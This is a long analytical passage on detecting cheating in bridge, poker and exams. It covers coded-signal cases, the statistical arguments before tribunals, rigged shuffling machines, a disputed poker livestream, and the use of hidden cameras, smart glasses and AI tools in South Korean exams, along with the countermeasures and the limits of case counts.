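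Screens don't block sound. According to Colapinto and Prince, the German doctors Michael Elinescu and Entscho Wladow used coded coughs and throat clearings at the world senior championship in Bali in October 2013. The two men denied it, and Wladow blamed asthma. Newton (2017), in *Michael Elinescu*, published the World Bridge Federation's account of what followed. A tribunal found them guilty in March 2014 and banned them from the federation's championships, for life as a pair and for ten years individually. They lost an appeal that July and then sued in Germany. In 2017 the German court dismissed their claim against the federation without deciding what the coughs meant, because the two men should have gone to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

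An official who hears a cough has no reason to suspect a code. To find one, he has to compare many coughs with the cards the cougher held, which requires a recording. The 2014 European championship in Opatija, Croatia, was the first bridge tournament that its organisers filmed in full and put online. The European Bridge League (EBL) had the recordings for more than a year before anyone examined them closely. Its president said that people began examining them only after public accusations in August and September 2015, according to the Neapolitan Club's *EBL President’s Report about Cheating* (2016).

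### Where Fisher and Schwartz put the board

The first of those accusations came from Boye Brogeland, a Norwegian professional who had just lost a match by one point to his former teammates Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz of Israel. Brogeland had collected dozens of deals on which they had made odd choices that worked. Woolsey, who had done the statistics in the coughing case, wrote that the deals were interesting but proved nothing, because Brogeland had not counted the pair's other deals. Kramnik's critics later made a similar complaint about the winning streaks he cited.

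Brogeland had also posted three videos that he and his wife had searched for signals without success. On 30 August Per-Ola Cullin, a Swedish player and former criminal judge, noticed where Schwartz had put the board, the flat holder in which the cards arrive at the table. It was a few inches to one side of the opening in the screen instead of in the middle. Fisher had put it in the same place on the previous deal. Both times, the other partner led a heart.

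Cullin watched the pair's other matches and came up with a complete code. In it, a player asked for a diamond by placing the board in the middle, a spade by pushing it through to the partner's side, a heart by placing it to one side of the opening, and a club by placing it to the other. The screen was there to stop signals, but it made the board's position easy to measure.

*Professional bridge has a cheating problem* quotes another expert, Weinstein, as saying that the pair handled the board and tray erratically when they were defending, which is when one of them has to choose an opening lead. If this were just a sloppy habit, it should have shown up on every deal.

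Woolsey endorsed the code within days, but his test was open to a reasonable objection. In *Statistical Opinion*, a paper written for the defence, the market analyst Jinjikhashvili (2016) pointed out that Woolsey had changed the meaning of the spade signal while going through the deals. A deal that helped shape a code can't also confirm it. Woolsey also had to judge from the cards which suit a player would have liked his partner to lead, which was a matter of opinion.

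Jinjikhashvili used the first match to establish the code and counted 12 relevant deals in the others, of which Woolsey's code was right on eight. Someone guessing among four equally likely suits would average three right, and would get at least eight only about once in 360 attempts. Jinjikhashvili argued that chance would produce such a result far more often than that. If Woolsey had misjudged two of his eight successes and picked the best of four sets of matches, the probability would be about 20%.

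The other defence paper, Liran's *Opinion*, may have helped the prosecution more than its author realised. Liran, a former teammate of the pair, examined 37 deals. At most 16 fitted the code, 12 contradicted it, two were unclear, and in seven the lead came too fast for a signal. Liran treated 16 out of 37, or 43%, as a failure. But a code with four meanings should fit only a quarter of the deals by luck, or seven of the 28 that either fitted or contradicted it. Luck would produce 16 or more matches about once in 3,400 tries. The real odds are less extreme, because Liran was generous to the accusers in reaching 16 and some of these deals had helped to suggest the code. Liran also found no pattern in other tournaments, which is a stronger point for the defence, though a pair may not use its code everywhere.

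Three federations found against the pair, who have always denied cheating. The European Bridge League's *EBL Disciplinary Commission 19.05.2016* (2016) announced five-year individual bans and a life ban on playing together. The pair did not appeal. The bridge website Neapolitan Club reported that the ACBL expelled them that summer after its ethics committee unanimously found "overwhelming evidence" of collusive cheating. According to *Statement by Mr Gilad Ofir* (Ofir, 2016), the Israeli federation's ethics committee also found them guilty in August of passing information illegally.

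### Vertical and horizontal cards

The second case began when Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch physicist and amateur bridge player, read about the Israeli pair and looked up videos of Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, Italians who played for Monaco and ranked first and second in the world. Within five minutes she noticed that they laid their opening leads on the table sometimes upright and sometimes sideways.

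According to the arbitration award, a match against Russia gave her the idea that the direction was a signal. Three more matches, against Poland, the Netherlands and England, suggested that a vertical card meant the leader held another high card in the suit (an ace, king or queen) and a horizontal card meant the leader did not. She then checked this code on two matches she had not yet used, against Norway and Sweden, and again on the Poland match.

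This code was easier to test than the one about the board because the record of the deal shows whether a player held a king, so nobody had to guess what he wanted.

Woolsey learned of Mevius's code but did not know which matches she had used. He added a second meaning for vertical cards, a singleton (the only card the leader held in that suit), and reported that the combined rule correctly predicted the card's direction in 82 of 85 leads. The result made headlines, but his sample included at least five of her six matches, so the test was partly circular. The EBL's experts later dropped the singleton rule because seven examples, one of them a failure, were too few to support it.

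Four counts appear in the award:

| Leads examined | Fits | Odds of this by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woolsey's sample, including matches used to find the code | 82 of 85 | 1 in 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| All usable leads in the championship, without the singleton rule | 104 of 112 | 1 in 6.8 × 10²⁰ |
| The seven matches Mevius had not used | 59 of 59 | 1 in 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| The 2013 Bermuda Bowl | 19 of 20 | 1 in about 5,500 |

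The first row treats each lead as a coin toss. The other rows use a fairer method, which allows for a player who simply prefers one direction. In the seven fresh matches, 27 of the 59 leads were vertical, and the leader had another high card on exactly those 27. If the players had placed 27 cards vertically without regard to what they held, the chance of a perfect match would have been about 1 in 4.8 × 10¹⁶, the number of ways to choose 27 leads out of 59.

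The third row matters most. Anyone who tries enough rules on the same videos will find one that fits. The defence showed this with a rule of its own, in which a vertical card meant an ace together with a four, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or a singleton if Nunes was leading. Greg Lawler, a mathematician working for the EBL, allowed for this by multiplying the chance that one code would fit by the number of codes tried. On cautious assumptions, he put the chance of 82 fits in 85 below 1 in 10¹⁴. Even if the volunteers had tried a million codes, the chance that any would fit so well was below 1 in 100 million. Testing the code on fresh matches removes the need to guess how many codes were tried, because only one is being tested.

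In July 2016 the EBL banned Fantoni and Nunes for five years individually and for life as a pair. They appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

### Why 59 out of 59 was not enough

In January 2018 a majority of the court's three arbitrators set the bans aside. The court applied the "comfortable satisfaction" standard of proof, which FIDE also uses in chess, and required a high level of certainty because the charge was so serious.

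The majority read Law 73 as requiring the EBL to prove the prearranged method itself, so it asked whether this code, used on every opening lead, made sense. It saw several problems. At least 15 leads lay at an angle between 20 and 70 degrees, which could have confused the partner. Eight of the 112 leads gave the wrong message. A bridge expert for the players had studied more than 50 deals and found 21 on which the code could not be applied, and five on which the partner's play made no sense if he had read the signal. The EBL's bridge expert called the code the best ever but had reviewed only eight to ten deals. The players' legal system of leads counted the jack as a high card, which the alleged code did not.

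Then two of the EBL's own statisticians said that the code might be incomplete. They presumably meant that the pair might have been doing even more than the EBL alleged. The majority instead concluded that the real code might be completely different or might not exist.

The statistics instead tested whether the direction of the card was related to the high cards, so a few errors hardly matter. Someone who knew only the direction of the 112 leads would have been right about the high cards 93% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who always guessed "no high card". A signal that accurate is useful even if it sometimes fails. The EBL suggested that the players had occasionally broken the pattern to avoid detection. That is possible, but a prosecutor could explain away the exceptions to any proposed code in the same way.

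The majority distrusted the data too. An EBL expert had answered the complaint about slanted cards by repeating the calculation with only the clearest ones, leaving out 35 of 104 leads in the strictest version. The arbitrators objected that leaving out awkward cards can only improve the fit. This is a fair criticism of that calculation but a weak one of the whole case, because the expert's first count had assigned every slanted card to the nearer direction and still found 104 fits. A defence expert had also written a program to measure the angles, and the EBL accepted his figures. In those figures, 98 of 113 cards were within 20 degrees of horizontal or vertical, and none were between 40 and 50.

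The award contains surprisingly little about the seven fresh matches. Its specific objection is to the 20 leads from the Bermuda Bowl, where the videos were too poor to show the direction reliably. Without those leads, the result is 59 out of 59.

The players' side had better arguments than the majority did about what such numbers can prove. One of its experts warned against the prosecutor's fallacy, though avoiding it changes little here. Even if only one pair in a million used such a code, the fresh matches would still put the odds that the players used one at about 48 billion to 1. But odds that high aren't believable, because a mistake in collecting the data is much more likely than 1 in 48 billion. Regan, who gave evidence for the players, raised this kind of doubt when he warned of bias in how people had classified the cards and of choices they had made after seeing the data.

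The EBL could have answered much of this with little effort by asking people who did not know the cards to record the directions, and by running the same test on other pairs in the same videos. Cullin, nervous after the scandal, checked his own leads from the championship and found cards lying "in all directions". A few dozen such checks would have given the arbitrators an idea of how honest players put down their cards.

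The court ruled that the EBL had not proved its case, but stressed that this did not mean the players were innocent of any wrongdoing. The EBL's president decided not to appeal, according to the Neapolitan Club (2018). The league still kept the pair out of its events, as the Dutch magazine IMP reported in *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018).

### Signals made with the anti-cheating equipment

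In 2015, after Brogeland confronted them with a tip from an anonymous source, a third pair, Josef Piekarek and Alexander Smirnov of Germany, admitted that they had signalled to each other. Fisher later said he had helped the source. The pair had shown the strength of their hands by where they laid the bidding cards on the tray. In their confession, excerpted by the Neapolitan Club, they said the tray was sometimes big enough to allow different positions. The EBL banned them for four years and from playing together for life, the English Bridge Union (2016) reported.

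Sending a message through the spacing of bids misuses a permitted channel. The tray exists to carry bids to the partner without the bidder's voice or face. A spectator who checked every bid would have found nothing wrong, because the extra message was in the spacing. Barriers can't help, since blocking the tray would stop the game. The remedy is to leave the sender fewer choices in how to place a bid, for example with a tray that has one slot for each bid.

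The same tipster named a Polish pair, Cezary Balicki and Adam Zmudzinski, who denied the charge. In 2017 the EBL's disciplinary commission found that the evidence did not support a conviction for illicit signalling. It found a breach of one regulation but imposed no penalty, according to the Neapolitan Club (2017). Without a confession, it was again hard to prove cheating from the position of cards on a tray.

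### Cameras, tablets and online play

The ACBL responded to the scandal by putting small cameras and microphones at the tables for the first time, from the quarter-finals on, at its championships in Denver in December 2015. It also set up a task force of eight leading players to speed up the handling of complaints. The American champion Jeff Meckstroth had reported his suspicions about Fantoni and Nunes in 2014 and spent more than a year pressing for action, though the ACBL said it had begun to monitor them. Cameras help most if somebody watches the recordings, and the volunteers of 2015 could do so only because the EBL had published its videos.

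A more thorough solution is to stop using physical cards. In Denver, Fred Gitelman, co-founder of the website Bridge Base Online, showed a tablet on which players at the table would move virtual cards. A virtual card always lies the same way and a virtual bid always appears in the same place, so the codes alleged against all four pairs in 2015 would have been impossible. Colapinto and Prince found that top players resisted the idea because they like the feel of real cards.

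Playing over the internet has the same advantage, but it lacks the screen, the barrier and the official in the room. Two partners at home can telephone each other. A camera on each player makes this harder, but it covers only part of a room, and a federation that can't find the call has to rely on the record of bids and plays. Bridge has one advantage over chess here, because a player who knows his partner's cards will keep making choices that his own cards don't justify. Investigators can look for these choices, provided they count all the deals and not only the suspicious ones, as Woolsey told Brogeland.

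Online broadcasts are another risk because they show all four hands. In March 2026, organisers of the Vanderbilt, a major American team event, uploaded the wrong deals to the live display, and some appeared online hours before they were played in two matches. The International Bridge Press Association's *Bulletin No. 734* (2026) judged the damage minimal because most of the 16 players concerned had been at the table during the broadcast and could not have seen it. A broadcast delay counted from the start of play would have prevented this only if the software had checked that play had begun.

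## Poker: leaks from the dealing equipment and the broadcast

A poker player who knows the other players' cards doesn't need an engine. Often he only needs to know whether he is ahead. Suppose a pot holds $300 after an opponent's bet, and calling the bet costs $100. If he wins one time in four, calling breaks even, because 0.25 × $300 = 0.75 × $100. If someone signals to him each time whether he is ahead, which takes only one bit of information, he calls only when he is and makes $75 on average.

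Organisers of chess and bridge use equipment to keep help out. In two poker disputes, the accusers said the help came from the organiser's own equipment: altered shuffling machines in New York and elsewhere, and the card readers behind a livestream in California. Several defendants in the New York case have pleaded guilty, but no court has found that anyone cheated on the California livestream.

### The shuffling machines

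On 23 October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against 31 people, including alleged members of three Mafia families, over rigged poker games dating back to 2019. The games were illegal, but the guests, who were often wealthy, thought they were fair. The *Indictment* (2025) in the U.S. District Court, Eastern District of New York, alleges that everyone else at the table was working together.

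The usual game was Texas Hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards, called hole cards, and everyone shares five face-up cards. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York describes the alleged scheme in *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families*. The shuffling machine read every card. Because the dealer always dealt in the same order, the machine could work out which player would win the hand. It sent the answer to an operator elsewhere, who passed it by mobile phone to a player known as the "Quarterback" or "Driver". He signalled to his partners, usually by touching certain chips or other objects on the table.

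The machine was therefore both the outgoing feed and the helper. The return channel was a human relay, much as in the French chess case. At a table of nine, naming the winner takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, but the team needs only 1 bit to know whether the winner is one of its own. The advice would also be better than any chess engine's, because it takes account of shared cards that nobody has seen yet.

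The people receiving the signals did not need much skill. According to the Associated Press' *Ex-NBA player Damon Jones is 1st to plead guilty in gambling sweep* (2026), prosecutors say Jones, a former basketball player, received $2,500 for a game in the Hamptons. He was told to watch the others in the scheme closely and to fold when in doubt.

An honest host could have broken this chain in several places. Banning phones at the table would have cut off the Quarterback. A radio-frequency scanner might have detected the machine, which had to transmit a new result for every hand. Cutting the deck after the shuffle would have helped less than one might expect, because a cut only moves a block of cards from the top to the bottom. Anyone who knows the original order and sees one card can work out the rest. A thorough shuffle by hand would make the known order useless, but it slows the game and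 means trusting the dealer again.

None of this helps when the host is part of the cheating, as prosecutors allege the organisers of the rigged games were. A guest could hardly have asked to inspect the shuffler and had no arbiter to complain to.

A Homeland Security official said that agents had uncovered the operation more than four years before the arrests. If so, they knew about it before the 2023 and 2024 games in which, according to the indictment, four guests lost about $2 million. Investigators presumably wanted evidence against the whole group. DeStefano (2026) reports in *Prosecutors in sprawling mob gambling case* that much of what they collected was phone location data, the contents of devices and iCloud accounts, and about 259 hours of audio and video.

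### Guilty pleas, and a trial in 2027

Jones pleaded guilty on 28 April 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January. *Angelo Ruggiero Jr., of Queens, Nicholas Minucci, of East Northport, plead guilty* (DeStefano, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 defendants had pleaded guilty by 28 July. A Missouri gambler also pleaded guilty in October (Law360, *NBA Bettor Pleads Out, Rozier And Pal Seek Separate Trials*), bringing the total to at least 16. *Co-defendant denies Billups gave him info, pleads guilty in NBA gambling case* (Rothstein, 2026) identifies the gambler as Eric Earnest.

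Shane Hennen, whom the indictment accuses of supplying cheating technology, has also pleaded guilty in the poker case, according to WWWZ-FM's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026). His plea is more relevant here than most because the suppliers were closest to the machines. Not everyone who pleaded guilty admitted to cheating. Joseph Lanni, for example, admitted only to running an illegal gambling business.

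The best-known defendant, the basketball coach Chauncey Billups, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that he was a "Face Card", a famous player who attracted guests to the table and took a share of the proceeds. He and several others were due to go on trial in November 2026, but the court has moved the trial to March 2027, according to Law360's *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027*. Earnest allegedly took part with him in rigged games in Las Vegas in 2019. When Earnest pleaded guilty, he denied that Billups had given him inside information, but that denial concerns the separate case about bets on basketball.

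No jury has yet heard the evidence, so the description of the machines is still the prosecutors' account. The law firm Dynamis LLP, in *United States v. Aiello*, calls the indictment "decidedly bare-bones for a case of this size". The firm was looking for weaknesses for a defence to exploit, but the criticism is fair, because the games that the indictment describes individually account for about $2.06 million of the alleged $7.15 million in losses. A trial should reveal much more about how the machines worked and how often the team used them.

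### Mike Postle and the livestream at Stones

Mike Postle played regularly in the livestreamed games at Stones Gambling Hall, near Sacramento. He won about $250,000 in mostly small-stakes games and finished ahead in nearly every session, according to Card Player's *Judge Dismisses Cheating Charges Against Mike Postle*. In 2019 fellow player Veronica Brill and several well-known professionals went through hours of footage and argued that he was cheating. Most thought he was getting his opponents' hole cards from the stream but could not firmly explain how, Card Player reported. Postle has always denied cheating.

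Viewers of a poker stream can see the hole cards because each card typically contains a tiny radio tag, which antennas under the table detect at each seat. A computer matches the tags to the players, and a producer adds the cards to the picture. Software then holds the finished video, often for half an hour, before sending it out.

This delay works much better in poker than in chess, because a poker hand is usually over within a few minutes. A player who sees the cards on a delayed broadcast learns only how his opponents played earlier hands.

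But the delay comes at the end of the process. The antennas, the computer and the producer's screen all handle the card data while the players are still betting, so anyone who can see that screen or connect to that computer can learn the hole cards immediately. If hole cards leak during a hand on a properly delayed stream, they must have leaked before the delay, so an investigator can start with a fairly short list of people and machines.

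### What the winnings could prove

The plaintiffs who later sued Postle alleged that he won 94% of his games between July 2018 and September 2019. That figure comes from *Stones Poker*, an anonymous repost of a news report, so it may be unreliable, but it is consistent with Card Player's "nearly every session".

A hypothetical example shows how unusual this would be. A very good player wins an average of 10 big blinds an hour, with a standard deviation of 50 (the big blind is the larger of the forced bets that start each hand). Over a five-hour session, he expects to win 50 big blinds, with a standard deviation of 50 × √5 ≈ 112, so he finishes ahead only about 67% of the time. His chance of winning at least 47 of 50 sessions, or 94%, is about 1 in 190,000.

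If he is good enough to win 19 big blinds an hour, he finishes ahead in 80% of sessions, and the chance rises to about 1 in 180. That chance depends heavily on how good he is, and poker has no equivalent of the chess rating to measure his skill. A player can also easily raise his share of winning sessions without cheating, by going home when he is ahead and staying when he is behind. He will then have many small wins and a few large losses.

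The money is harder to explain this way. Another repost, also titled *Stones Poker*, gives the usual stakes as $1/$3 and $5/$5. With a big blind of $5, $250,000 is 50,000 big blinds. At 10 big blinds an hour, winning that much would take 5,000 hours, or about 77 hours a week for 15 months. The real stakes were sometimes higher, because players can agree to extra forced bets, and weak opponents may have lost unusually fast. Critics also noticed Postle because he won so much, which raises the same look-elsewhere problem as Nakamura's streaks. Still, results like these would justify an investigation in any game.

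Investigators would have to check, as in bridge, whether Postle's own cards justified his decisions. The stream footage shows everyone's cards, so a lucky fold looks to viewers like knowledge of the opponents' cards. Investigators could test his play more fairly by taking every hand from a fixed set of sessions, hiding the opponents' cards, and asking strong players what they would do. They could then check whether Postle's departures from that advice worked out more often than those of other regulars on the same stream. Sessions without working card readers would be even more useful, because a player who relied on the feed should do worse in them.

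### How the lawsuits ended

Some 88 players sued Postle, Stones and Justin Kuraitis, the tournament director who ran the stream, for $30 million. In June 2020 a federal judge in Sacramento granted all three defendants' motions to dismiss, but allowed the plaintiffs to file an amended case against the casino. California law does not let people sue to recover gambling losses, according to *Stones Poker*. Courts normally decide such motions by assuming the allegations are true and asking whether the law would offer a remedy, so the dismissal did not settle whether Postle cheated.

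Most of the plaintiffs then accepted a settlement from Stones and Kuraitis. A source at Stones called the payment "nominal", and the plaintiffs' lawyer said that neither the casino nor Kuraitis had been involved in any cheating. In August 2020 a Nevada judge dismissed a separate suit against Postle on jurisdictional grounds, as Card Player's *Marle Cordeiro’s Nevada-Based Lawsuit Against Mike Postle Dismissed By Judge* reports.

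FIDE and the bridge federations had panels that could hear the evidence and reach a verdict, but the Stones players had only the courts. There, the casino first said that it had found no evidence of cheating. It then argued that it owed the players no duty, according to Card Player's *Stones Claims "No Duty To Gamblers" In Second Motion To Dismiss*. Whatever its legal merits, that argument is a poor basis for security, because if the casino has no duty to protect the players, it is unclear who should check its control room.

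### Protecting the machines and the feed

An organiser who does want to protect players can inspect and seal the equipment, restrict the control room, log access, or keep the hole cards from everyone until the hand is over. These measures address different weaknesses:

| Control | Against an altered shuffler | Against a leaked card feed | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, inspected equipment | Can reveal that someone has opened or replaced the machine | Can reveal a device added to the table or computer | Staff misusing their normal access |
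| Restricted control room | Little effect | Fewer people see the cards live | Anyone allowed in; a remote connection |
| Access logs | Show who serviced the machine | Show who opened the live view | Someone looking over a colleague's shoulder |
| Later release of hole cards | No effect | Staff have nothing to pass on during the hand | Tampering with the card readers themselves |

A seal means little if the organiser both applies and checks it. It also shows only that nobody has opened the machine since it was sealed, so an inspector first has to establish that the machine and its software were sound. Licensed casinos have reason to do this inspection. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Rigged Poker Games* (2025) points to a WIRED video entitled *I Cheated At Poker By Hacking A Casino Card Shuffling Machine*.

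Access logs rarely stop a leak, but they make one easier to investigate. Investigators can check whether a player's results are much better when a particular employee has the live view open. Logs can also clear an employee who was not connected at the time, as long as suspects cannot edit them.

Releasing the cards later is probably the best of these controls for a livestream, because nobody then has to be trusted with them during the hand. The card readers could encrypt each hand and unlock it for the producer only after the betting has finished. Staff could no longer correct a misread card during the hand, and the commentators would have to work from a recording. Viewers would hardly notice, because the stream already runs half an hour behind play.

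## Exams: earpieces, smart glasses and networks switched off

While a card room can keep the hole cards from its own staff until a hand is over, an exam board has to show its questions to every candidate, and any of them might have a hidden camera. The camera used to be little use without somebody outside who could answer the questions quickly, but now a phone can send the picture to an AI model.

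### A helper for the price of a subscription

Human helpers are hard to recruit and hard to keep quiet. *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal* (Ganglani, 2026) mentions an 18-year-old in Japan whom authorities referred to prosecutors over a university entrance exam. According to local media, the applicant had used smart glasses and recruited tutors to help answer the questions. Each tutor in such a scheme has to know the subject, be free during the exam and answer before time runs out. Any of them could also become a witness, as Marzolo did in the French chess case.

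An AI model has none of these drawbacks. It is available at any hour, answers quickly, and can help many people at once. Ganglani reports that in October 2025 at least 40 students at South Korea's Yonsei University used ChatGPT and other AI tools to cheat in a midterm test. A group of that size using a human helper would have needed an organiser, and somebody would probably have revealed the cheating.

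An AI helper can still leave evidence. A commercial service may store the photographs it received and the times they arrived, and investigators would learn much more from those records than they did from Marzolo's phone bill. If the model runs on the candidate's own computer, investigators have to find that computer to look for similar records.

Sending a photograph of the questions out of a multiple-choice exam takes far more data than sending the answers back. The answers to 40 questions with five options each take 40 × log₂ 5 ≈ 93 bits, about the size of a 12-letter text message. A legible photograph of one page might take 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits. The candidate also has to point a lens at the paper, perhaps several times, in front of a proctor. Exam staff therefore have a better chance of noticing the questions being sent out than the answers coming in, at least in a multiple-choice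 test. An essay takes far more data to return, so the candidate needs something to read it from or a voice to dictate it.

### The top scorer in the tax exam

Han Won-seok came first in South Korea's 2026 tax accountant exam. He answered 159 of the 160 first-stage questions correctly, and three months later scored 663 out of 800 in the written second stage. Tax accountants and lawyers called his first-stage result "close to impossible", according to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026). In one of the four subjects Han was tested on, most candidates averaged about 30 points out of 100.

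The agency that ran the exam at first found no concrete evidence against Han. Four proctors had supervised him over the two stages, and none had noticed anything suspicious. But he had posted his scores in an online community for tax accountants and said he had passed by studying on his own, which led people to examine the scores more closely. After first denying it, he admitted on 15 November that he had cheated with a hidden camera and generative AI. He said he had cheated the same way in the first round of the exam for certified public accountants.

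The experts who doubted him were right that he had help, but they wrongly guessed that he wore smart glasses. The main advantage of judging by results is that it can detect help without identifying the device. The Korea Times' *NTS invalidates top scorer's tax accountant exam result for cheating* (2026) reports that he told police he had hidden the camera in a correction tape dispenser and used a modified calculator to have his phone send the pictures to a laptop at home. The AI's answers came back to a tiny monitor. A proctor could have inspected his glasses in every session without finding anything, because the equipment looked like stationery. On 8 December the National Tax Service invalidated his result and barred him from the exam for five years.

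Han might have escaped detection if he had deliberately missed 40 questions in the first stage. He would still have scored 300 out of 400, and probably nobody would have written to a newspaper about it. This limits what the authorities can hope to find in the wider investigation that followed, which covers 528 categories of national qualification according to Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026). They can start by looking for improbable scores, but someone who wanted only to pass has no reason to produce one.

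### What gave the glasses away

Smart glasses can combine the camera, the connection and the display in one object that many candidates have good reason to wear. The Korean organiser of TOEIC, a test of workplace English, detected its first two cases involving them on 10 and 31 May 2026. *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in both cases proctors became suspicious of the glasses themselves and intervened. The organiser had trained them to recognise such devices. By June it had opened disciplinary proceedings but had not announced a finding.

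Invigilators in Guangzhou, China, noticed a green light in the lens of a student's glasses, according to Dunya News' *AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China* (2026). South China Agricultural University disciplined several students that summer for bringing smart glasses and other electronics into exam rooms. Students there told reporters that staff were checking black-framed glasses especially carefully, according to Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026). The University of Auckland also penalised a student who wore smart glasses in a test, according to fijivillage's *Uni student penalised after being caught wearing smart glasses in test* (2026).

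The known signs of smart glasses are therefore an odd-looking frame and a visible glow from the display. Chung-Ang University's medical school in Seoul told its supervisors to watch for unusually thick frames and for candidates who keep touching them. These instructions are sensible, but they are based on the glasses that people have managed to spot. Jung (2026), in *As AI glasses get harder to detect*, describes a Samsung model unveiled in July 2026 that has slim frames and no display and is difficult to tell from ordinary glasses. Without a display, it can't glow in the wearer's eye, but it has to play its answers aloud, and somebody at the next desk might hear them.

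The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied cheating with smart glasses in the summer of 2026. It compared the hardware, connection and real-time AI performance of two consumer models, then tried six ways of detecting the one it considered the main threat. It concluded that the defence has to rely mostly on people for now, and recommends strict bans on devices, patrols that look for particular behaviour, and physical inspection of frames.

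That result makes sense, because ordinary glasses contain metal too, and a radio scanner that picks up a signal in a full hall does not show who is wearing the device. Someone holding the glasses can look for the features listed in HKUST's guide for its exam staff, *Wearable AI Devices in Examinations* (2026): thick arms, camera lenses, buttons or touch-sensitive areas, speaker openings, charging contacts and indicator lights. Any device that records and runs on a battery will probably have at least two of these, however slim it is.

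Earpieces are harder to inspect because nobody can see one deep in the ear canal. Hill (2026), in *Inside the booming business of high-tech exam cheating*, found sellers advertising them to young people on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, with slogans about not getting caught. But an earpiece only brings answers in, so the candidate also needs a way to send the questions out, such as a camera. If a search finds the camera, the earpiece is nearly useless unless the exam paper has leaked.

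### Three alarms at the college entrance exam

Han confessed four days before the College Scholastic Ability Test, which more than half a million South Koreans took on 19 November 2026. Some lawmakers wanted to postpone the exam, but the education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, refused. The government improvised safeguards instead. It put at least one supervisor trained to recognise smart glasses at each of the 1,300 sites, blocked public Wi-Fi there, and had proctors check candidates' glasses in every session.

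Authorities also used the country's disaster warning system, sending three emergency alerts to phones nationwide during the day. The alerts sound a loud alarm even on a muted phone. The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) reports that they exposed 31, 11 and 12 candidates, or 54 of the 111 the ministry had counted by the next day as caught with illegal devices. Proctors found another 52 by other means and caught the other five using a device.

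An alert is cheap, reaches every site at once, and makes a hidden phone ring, which reveals where it is. It can't reach a phone that is switched off or has no mobile connection, and it doesn't make glasses or cameras ring. The third alert exposed 12 people 36 minutes after the second, so the first two had missed some phones, and there is no reason to think the third reached them all.

The government had also stationed extra proctors at every site to monitor Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown* (Jung, 2026) reports that they accounted for two of the 98 cases counted by the evening of the exam. That is a weak result for at least 1,300 people, unless their presence deterred other candidates. The five suspected cases of use involved smart glasses, a miniature camera with wireless earphones, a phone aimed at the exam paper, and two phones in toilets,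 a place a chess player had also used to cheat.

A ringing phone proves that a candidate had it, but not that he meant to use it. Many of the 54 had presumably forgotten to hand theirs in. The ministry filed criminal complaints against only six candidates. Xinhua's *Cheating cases in S. Korea's college entrance exam surge nearly 70 pct* (2026) reports that one of the complaints was for possessing smart glasses.

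### Why the number of cases is not the number of cheats

The full count for the day was 474 violations of all kinds, up from 279 the year before. IANS's *Exam misconduct cases in S. Korea rise 70 pc* (2026) breaks it down:

| Violation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Possession of other electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Writing after the final bell | 25 | 127 |
| Breaking answer-sheet rules in the social studies session | 74 | 127 |

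The rise in the first row may owe more to stricter enforcement and new alerts than to a wave of AI cheating. The number of candidates who wrote after the bell, which has nothing to do with AI, rose even faster, fivefold, probably because nervous proctors enforced every rule more strictly. The alerts were also new, and without the 54 cases they exposed, the smart-device figure would have been 58. That is still almost twice the 2025 figure, so there may have been a real increase, though stricter proctors could also account for it.

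England's figures are steadier. Ofqual regulates the exams that pupils there take at about 16 and 18. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level*, its report, counts 5,025 cases of student malpractice in summer 2025, of which 2,225 (44.3%) involved phones or other communication devices. The year before, 2,140 of 5,155 cases involved such devices. In 2025, 4,735 students received at least one penalty, about 0.3% of those with results.

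Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* mentions 1,125 cases in 2025 in which students lost an entire GCSE or A level for malpractice, and nearly 2,000 in which they lost marks. These totals cover every kind of malpractice, not only the use of devices.

Ofqual counts only cases that led to a penalty, which had to be issued by 12 November 2025 according to its *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). The figure therefore understates cheating by leaving out unfinished cases and everyone whom the invigilators missed. It also overstates cheating by including students who broke the rules by taking a phone into the hall, whether or not they looked at it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

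Comparing the two countries shows that such rates are a poor measure of dishonesty. England had one device case for about every 620 students. South Korea, with both kinds of device case combined, had one for about every 3,000 candidates. The fivefold difference doesn't mean that English teenagers are five times as dishonest, because they sit many papers over several weeks instead of one exam on one day, and their schools and regulators have different rules about what counts as a case.

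The trend in the number of candidates caught can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 candidates use hidden devices one year and proctors catch 5% of them, or 50. The next year 2,000 candidates use them, but the devices are smaller and proctors catch only 2.5%. The official figure is again 50, so a minister can announce that the situation is stable even though cheating has doubled.

A better estimate would need a random sample. An exam board could pick 1,000 candidates by lot and examine everything they brought to their desks. If it found nothing, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 candidates were carrying a device that the search would find, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This estimate would exclude devices that a search can't find, but it would still be more informative than another year of counting the candidates who were caught.

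### Searching half a million people who have mostly done nothing

The Korean checks also affected candidates who had done nothing wrong. Park (2026), in *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears*, spoke to a student who worried that his ordinary horn-rimmed glasses would make proctors suspicious. He had heard of others switching to metal frames. The government had advised candidates not to wear buttoned clothes, which could conceal cameras, and a proctor at one school put a sticker over a student's button. Another student complained that he did not know what to pack because the rules changed so often that week.

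Suppose half of 500,000 candidates wear glasses and proctors check them in each of five sessions, making 1.25 million checks. If proctors wrongly suspect an ordinary pair once in every 10,000 checks, 125 honest candidates will face an unpleasant interruption. Smart glasses are presumably rare enough that most suspicions will be mistaken, as only one confirmed case of their use was reported that day.

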